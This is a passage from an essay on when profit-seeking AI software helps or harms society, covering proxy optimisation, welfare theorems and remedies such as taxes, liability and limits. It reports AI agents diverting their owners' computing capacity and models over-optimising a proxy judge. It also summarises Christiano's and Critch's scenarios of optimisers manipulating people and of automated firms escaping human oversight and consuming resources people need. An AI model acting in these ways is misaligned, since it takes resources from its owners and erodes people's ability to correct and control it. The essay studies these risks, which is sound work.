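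Shared mistakes can also help buyers. Suppose a monopolist makes a product for $4 and sells it for $10, which is what each buyer thinks it is worth. If every agent wrongly refuses to pay more than $7, the monopolist does best to charge $7, and each buyer gains $3. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which such lower prices help consumers more than their agents' bad choices hurt them.

### When such a market would still be efficient

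Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, works out what the first welfare theorem would require in an economy full of AI agents. The theorem treats machines as tools and assumes that people make their own choices. Perrier allows an AI system to be a tool, a delegate that chooses on someone's behalf, or a being whose welfare counts. He doesn't claim that any present system belongs in the last group. Whether a system belongs there matters because an economy in which machines make only machines is a disaster for people but might not be one for the machines.

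He proves that a competitive market is still efficient if it meets seven conditions. Besides the usual ones, such as buyers and sellers who can't influence prices, three deal with problems that AI could make more common:

- A delegate must choose what is best for the person it serves, or a charge must correct the difference.
- Nobody may manipulate another person's beliefs or preferences without paying for it or facing rules against it.
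- Buyers must be able to verify what they are buying and who is liable for it.

Pinter's agents fail the first condition, and machines with hidden software fail the third. A market that fails a condition may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

Perrier also puts a limit on how much a person can lose through a bad delegate. If an agent's valuations are never wrong by more than $5, and it chooses between two baskets of goods that cost the same, the person it buys for can lose at most $10, twice the largest error. For example, the agent might value a basket worth $100 to her at $95, and one worth $91 at $96. It would buy the second, and she would lose $9. This limit is reassuring for small errors in everyday shopping, but it doesn't cover harm to other people, such as Pinter's common loss.

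The condition on delegates also comes close to assuming the answer. The corrective charge has to make the agent choose as its owner would want, so whoever sets the charge must know how the agent's goals differ from the owner's. The owner in Pinter's model knows this and still can't stop the diversion, and the owner of a real agent may not even know what it is optimising.

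## What separates the cases where profit helps from those where it harms

Profit-seeking software is most likely to correct a social problem when a price reflects the problem, when the owner earns money by fixing it, and when making it worse wouldn't pay better. The table shows whether each case meets these three conditions. Some cases have two rows because the same software corrected one problem and ignored or worsened another.

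| Case | Does a price reflect the problem? | Does fixing it pay? | Could making it worse pay more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery: evening power shortage | Yes | Yes | Only for an owner of many plants |
| Battery: carbon emissions | Not without a carbon charge | No | Yes, when coal power is cheap |
| Forecasters in a laboratory bubble | No, the price itself is wrong | Not among trend-followers | Yes |
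| Speculators in a real bubble | No, the price itself is wrong | Only if they can sell short and wait | Yes, by buying ahead of the crowd |
| Lending: good borrowers whom others refuse | Yes, as lost interest | Yes | No |
| Lending: borrowers who don't compare offers | No | No | Yes, by charging them more |
| Medicare reviews | Only through the vendor's fee | Yes, for useless treatments | Yes, by refusing needed ones too |
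| Rents: empty flats in a slump | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rents: weak competition | No | No | Yes |
| Social media feeds | No, users pay nothing | Only if unhappy users leave | Yes |
| Bargaining over smoke | Only once somebody offers to pay | Yes, if everyone's losses are known | Yes, by threatening to make more smoke |
| AI agents that divert computing capacity | Partly | Partly | Yes, for the agent |

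Profit does the most good in the cases of the power shortage, the refused borrowers and the empty flats. In each, something valuable was going to waste, so the owner could make money without taking it from anyone. In most harmful cases, the extra profit comes at the expense of a tenant, a patient, a borrower or a user.

### When more optimisation starts to hurt

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a mathematical reason to expect this pattern. In their model, a person values several things but gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. They assume that:

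- more of each thing is always better
- resources are limited, so at some point more of one thing means less of another
- the objective never changes, and the machine keeps going until it can't score any higher.

If the machine settles, everything missing from its objective will be at the lowest possible level. If anything missing were above that level, the machine could raise its score by using up a little more of it, so it wouldn't have settled yet.

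Suppose a town has 10 units of resources to divide between a good that firms sell and clean air, which nobody owns. Its welfare is

ln(units of the priced good) + ln(units of clean air)

where ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. A program that makes money from the priced good moves the town down this table.

| Priced good | Clean air | Welfare |
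|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

At first the town has plenty of clean air and few goods, so the program improves people's lives. Welfare peaks at 5 units of each. At 8 units of goods and 2 of clean air, it is back to its starting level of 2.77, and beyond that the town would have been better off without the program. Optimising the priced good more effectively therefore helps up to a point and does harm after it. The owner can't see that point in the accounts, because sales rise throughout.

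Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a social media feed. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of posts and the well-being of the community, and the feed's value is the sum of the four. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the feed starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. Software that maximises revenue and engagement first raises the total to 20, with all four at 5. As it continues, diversity and well-being fall to zero and the total drops to about 14. Adding engagement to the target doesn't prevent the fall, and the same thing happens with any other pair.

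Experiments have found similar curves. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised language models to please an imitation of a judge. The imitation's scores kept rising, while the judge's own scores rose and then fell. (The judge was itself a model, so that the researchers could consult it cheaply.)

### What the theorem leaves open

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which fully optimising an incomplete objective pushes welfare below any given level, however low. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or very undesirable, and something the objective omits must be able to fall far enough. Clean air is one such thing, because the town's welfare falls without limit as the air runs out.

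Whether maximising one good helps or harms can depend on how much of each good the world already has. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* considers a world with two valuable things, happiness and beauty, and a machine that maximises only happiness. Resources allow about 3.32 units of each, or about 4.25 units of happiness with no beauty. The machine raises the total from 4 to 4.25 if the world starts with 2 units of each, but lowers it from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts with 3 of each. The damage is limited because beauty can't fall below zero.

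A law can set such a limit. If it requires the town to keep at least 3 units of clean air, the program stops at 7 and 3, where welfare is 3.04. That is higher than the 2.77 the town began with, although a town that began at 5 and 5 would still end up worse off.

Neth also objects that the theorem excludes any world with a limit to how bad things can get, even though incomplete objectives can do harm there too. He proposes a simpler condition. If something the objective omits is above its minimum today, and any outcome with it at its minimum would be worse than today, then full optimisation must leave people worse off. This version requires only that people can rank outcomes. It is plausible for clean air but harder to apply to rents, because nothing suggests that software could push a tenant's income after rent all the way to its minimum.

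Both arguments are about the end result of optimisation, and neither shows how long it takes to get there or guarantees an early period of improvement. A Medicare vendor can earn the same fee for refusing a needed treatment as for refusing a useless one, so it might do harm from the start.

The laboratory bubbles follow a different pattern, because models of middling ability caused them, not the strongest ones. In a market of identical copies, every copy can forecast accurately by forecasting the true value. Strong optimisers therefore did well by being right in those markets, but not among trend-followers.

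### From one program to a whole economy

Some people who worry about AI think the town's story applies to whole economies. Many institutions reward something close to what people want, and they work well as long as nobody is very good at exploiting the difference. When few people knew how to make a website addictive, most sites had to be useful or entertaining to attract visitors. On this view, markets do good partly because firms overlook many harmful ways to make money, and AI will find them.

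Better technology also helps people make good products and catch cheats. The argument depends on exploitation improving faster than both. That is plausible for advertising but far from obvious for the whole economy.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls an AI system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society, counting everyone it affects. In one example, Ted wants to screen job applications without racial bias, so he removes race from the data, but his program infers it from names, addresses and schools. In another, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on his social network, and continues even after he learns that it is increasing political polarisation.

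When an AI agent diverts its owner's computing capacity, the owner is in Ted's position and would welcome a better program, so better engineering should reduce the problem. When an algorithm keeps rents high, the landlord is in Mark's position. He already has the program he wants, and somebody else has to give him a reason to change it. Better engineering does nothing for his tenants and could raise their rents further.

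Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes what might happen if problems like Mark's multiplied. Trial and error is a good way to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to measure, but a bad way to help him decide whether he should, because no quick measurement shows that he chose well. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects society to get better at reaching measurable goals while people lose influence over goals that are hard to measure. He predicts that profit would at first reflect what firms do for their customers, but that firms would eventually earn it mostly by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing.

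People would notice the early failures and choose better measures. Christiano thinks the economy would eventually become too complicated for them to do this without help, so they would give the job to software that itself optimized for something easy to measure. Most people would get richer for a while, and they would disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

The existing evidence supports only the first steps of this forecast. People rate flattering chatbots more highly, and angry political posts get clicks from readers who would rather not see them. But both effects are modest, and neither is evidence that people would lose the ability to respond.

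### Companies that no longer need people

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which companies, unlike Christiano's, gradually stop needing human customers. Businesses adopt software that manages their staff, and those without it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other, until they can mine, build and manufacture without outside help. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can prove in court that these companies do harm. Their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. The companies eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

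Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers. In another version, banks automate and governments demand better reports, but the countries with the loosest rules grow fastest and the others relax theirs to keep up. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all. He concludes that shutting down or correcting one company might not help, since another could take over its role.

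Critics of this scenario argue that software that really serves a company's shareholders should use some of the company's wealth to get them food and water when these run short. Feeding people would cost an enormously productive economy very little, so a company that did it could still compete. But each board might give its software a little more freedom than it would like, because its rivals are doing the same and the boards can't agree to stop. Whether this leads to disaster depends on how much a company loses by consulting its board, which nobody has measured.

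*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also argues that economies serve people largely because they need people. Workers earn money by being useful, and firms compete to sell them what they want. Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the total. If AI does the work, most of the income will no longer go to workers, and firms will have less reason to care what people want.

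Suppose that a town's residents can pay $1,000 a year for the food from a hectare of land, and a company offers $800 to put computers on it. The land grows food. If automation halves the residents' incomes, they can pay only $500, and the computers get the land. The residents need the food as much as before. (The figures are illustrative.)

This harm can occur without a market failure. Every price could be accurate and every trade voluntary, and the result would still be efficient under the first welfare theorem. More accurate prices wouldn't help the residents, because their problem is a lack of income.

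Governments could tax the computers' owners and give the money to the residents. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have also depended on people for taxes, labour and soldiers. A state that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies could spend their profits on influencing it. People might then have a comfortable income but little say over how long it continued.

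*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while firms still needed many human workers, those workers would keep their wages and much of their political influence.

### Replies on behalf of markets

The machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has a single objective, whereas the millions of firms and customers in a market pursue different ends. A harm that one firm ignores may be an opportunity for another. If one feed bores its users, for example, a rival can offer a better one.

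Dividing production among many firms helps when they ignore different things, but not in the town, where every firm ignores clean air. If 100 firms share production there, each will expand as long as one more unit earns a profit. None of them wants to leave the town with only one unit of clean air, but their separate decisions can have that result. A single owner of the whole town might even stop expanding sooner, because he would have to breathe the air.

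Defenders of markets also reply that competition and law restrain each firm. Competition protects customers who can judge what they are buying and go elsewhere, though not a factory's neighbours, or students who dislike a platform but can't leave it.

Law can protect outsiders too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that contracts between people, like an AI's instructions, are incomplete and depend on an external structure. A courier whose contract pays per parcel knows without being told that he shouldn't drive across a garden to save time. The paper proposes research on AI that can fill gaps in its instructions as people do. Such an AI would take account of many harms that its owner forgot to mention, but it might not help when the owner knows about the harm and wants the profit anyway.

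Firms can also change the law, as Christiano and Kulveit et al. both stress. So far the evidence is mixed. RealPage had to change its software despite its size, but the law still barely covers separate pricing programs.

Another reply is that prices rise as things grow scarce, as in Hayek's tin example, so an economy shouldn't use up something valuable without regard to its value. In the town, one more unit of something is worth roughly 1 divided by the number of units there are. With 9 units of the good and 1 of clean air, another unit of the good is worth about 0.11 and another unit of clean air is worth 1. If somebody owned the air and could charge for it, firms would have stopped at 5 units of each.

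The reply therefore works for anything with an owner and a price, which includes most of what people buy. It can even apply to AI agents that work against their owners, since in Pinter's model the scarcity of useful work makes diversion more expensive. But no one owns the clean air in the town, so a firm's costs don't change as that air becomes more valuable.

Scarcity can also give people a reason to create a price. Harold Demsetz argued in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967) that property rights appear when they become worth the trouble of enforcing. His example was hunters in Labrador, who divided the forest into family territories once the fur trade made beavers valuable. Governments have since created markets in fishing quotas and pollution permits. But these often came only after serious damage, and software that expands quickly leaves less time to create them.

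Finally, governments pursue proxies too. A police force can reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it, and Christiano expects AI to make such failures worse in law enforcement and legislation. A government agency decided to pay Medicare's vendors for each refusal. Companies also have a stronger motive to influence a rule than the public does, because each company may gain millions from a change that costs each citizen a few cents.

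A regulator is likely to do better than a failed market where it can measure the harm directly, as with a power plant's carbon emissions. It is less likely to do so where the harm depends on private facts, such as how much a patient needs an injection. So a market's failure doesn't by itself show that a regulator would do better.

### Comparing the remedies

Governments and companies can change how much money a harmful action makes, who pays for the damage, what the software maximises, or what it is able to do.

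| Remedy | What it changes | What somebody has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on harm | The profit from each harmful action | How much harm the action does |
| Liability | Who bears the loss afterwards | Who caused the harm, and how much |
| Different target | What the software maximises | A better measure of what people want |
| Limit on optimisation | How far the software can go | Roughly where the danger begins |

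A tax does not change the software or its instruction. In the town, suppose firms earn, on the next unit, 1 divided by the number of units sold, ignoring other costs. A charge of 0.2 for each unit of clean air they use makes them stop at 5 and 5, the best outcome. The carbon charge on the battery works the same way.

A charge set at the right level can become too low when the software improves. Suppose better marketing doubles what firms earn on each unit without making the good any more useful. If the charge stays at 0.2, firms will keep selling until no clean air is left. The government would have to raise the charge to 0.4 to stop them at 5 units sold and 5 units of clean air left. A sales limit of 5 units would have worked both before and after the change.

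Martin Weitzman explained how to choose between a tax and a limit in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). When a government is unsure what it will cost firms to cut back, a limit is safer if the harm rises steeply with the amount, and a tax is better if the cost of cutting back rises steeply. A single battery's carbon barely changes how much harm the next tonne does, so a tax suits it. A limit suits something that suddenly becomes dangerous beyond a certain point.

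Liability doesn't require anyone to foresee the harm, because a court can assess it afterwards. But somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to a company and sue. A tenant who overpays by $25 a month can do this only by joining many others, and a reader misled by a false post usually can't do it at all.

The company must also be able to pay for the damage it causes. Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a company worth $100 million has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the company's expected loss is only $1 million, because a court can't take more than the company has. The company therefore wouldn't spend $3 million on a precaution that removes the risk. A law could require it to insure against the full $1 billion. An insurer would then charge at least $10 million if the company didn't take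 the precaution, so the company would pay for the precaution.

Changing the target can be the easiest remedy. The software that chose hospital patients for extra help became much fairer once it predicted health as well as cost. People can also keep changing the target as circumstances change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this steadily improves welfare if the machine wastes nothing, the target always includes whatever matters most at the time, and the machine moves slowly enough for people to keep up. In the town, people would tell the program to make more of the good until they had 5 units, then stop it.

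Neth replies that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about, so they may not know what matters most at the time. He suggests the more modest rule of stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse. People need only a rough sense of whether things are getting better or worse to follow this rule, but they may be slow to notice harms that build up over years. The rule also works only if the owner wants to stop or a regulator can force the owner to stop.

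*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several works that propose limiting optimisation to protect against badly chosen goals. The strictest limit would forbid the machine from changing anything its objective omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain in the machine's score is then a real gain, provided the score correctly values the things it includes. But in the town, this rule would keep clean air at 8 units forever and prevent the useful move to 5 and 5.

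Looser limits, such as trading halts in a falling market and bans on pooling landlords' private data, can stop good actions as well as bad ones. For instance, a limit on how often batteries may trade would save coal but also waste surplus solar power. Most limits also have to cover a whole industry, so that careful firms don't lose business to careless ones.

Limits are most valuable where the other remedies all fail. If AI agents could cause a loss that destroyed much of a country's output, no company or insurer could pay the damages. Setting a tax would require an estimate of a risk that nobody has measured. A government could still forbid companies to give their agents certain kinds of access until independent testers had checked the agents, and it would need only a rough idea of which kinds of access are dangerous.
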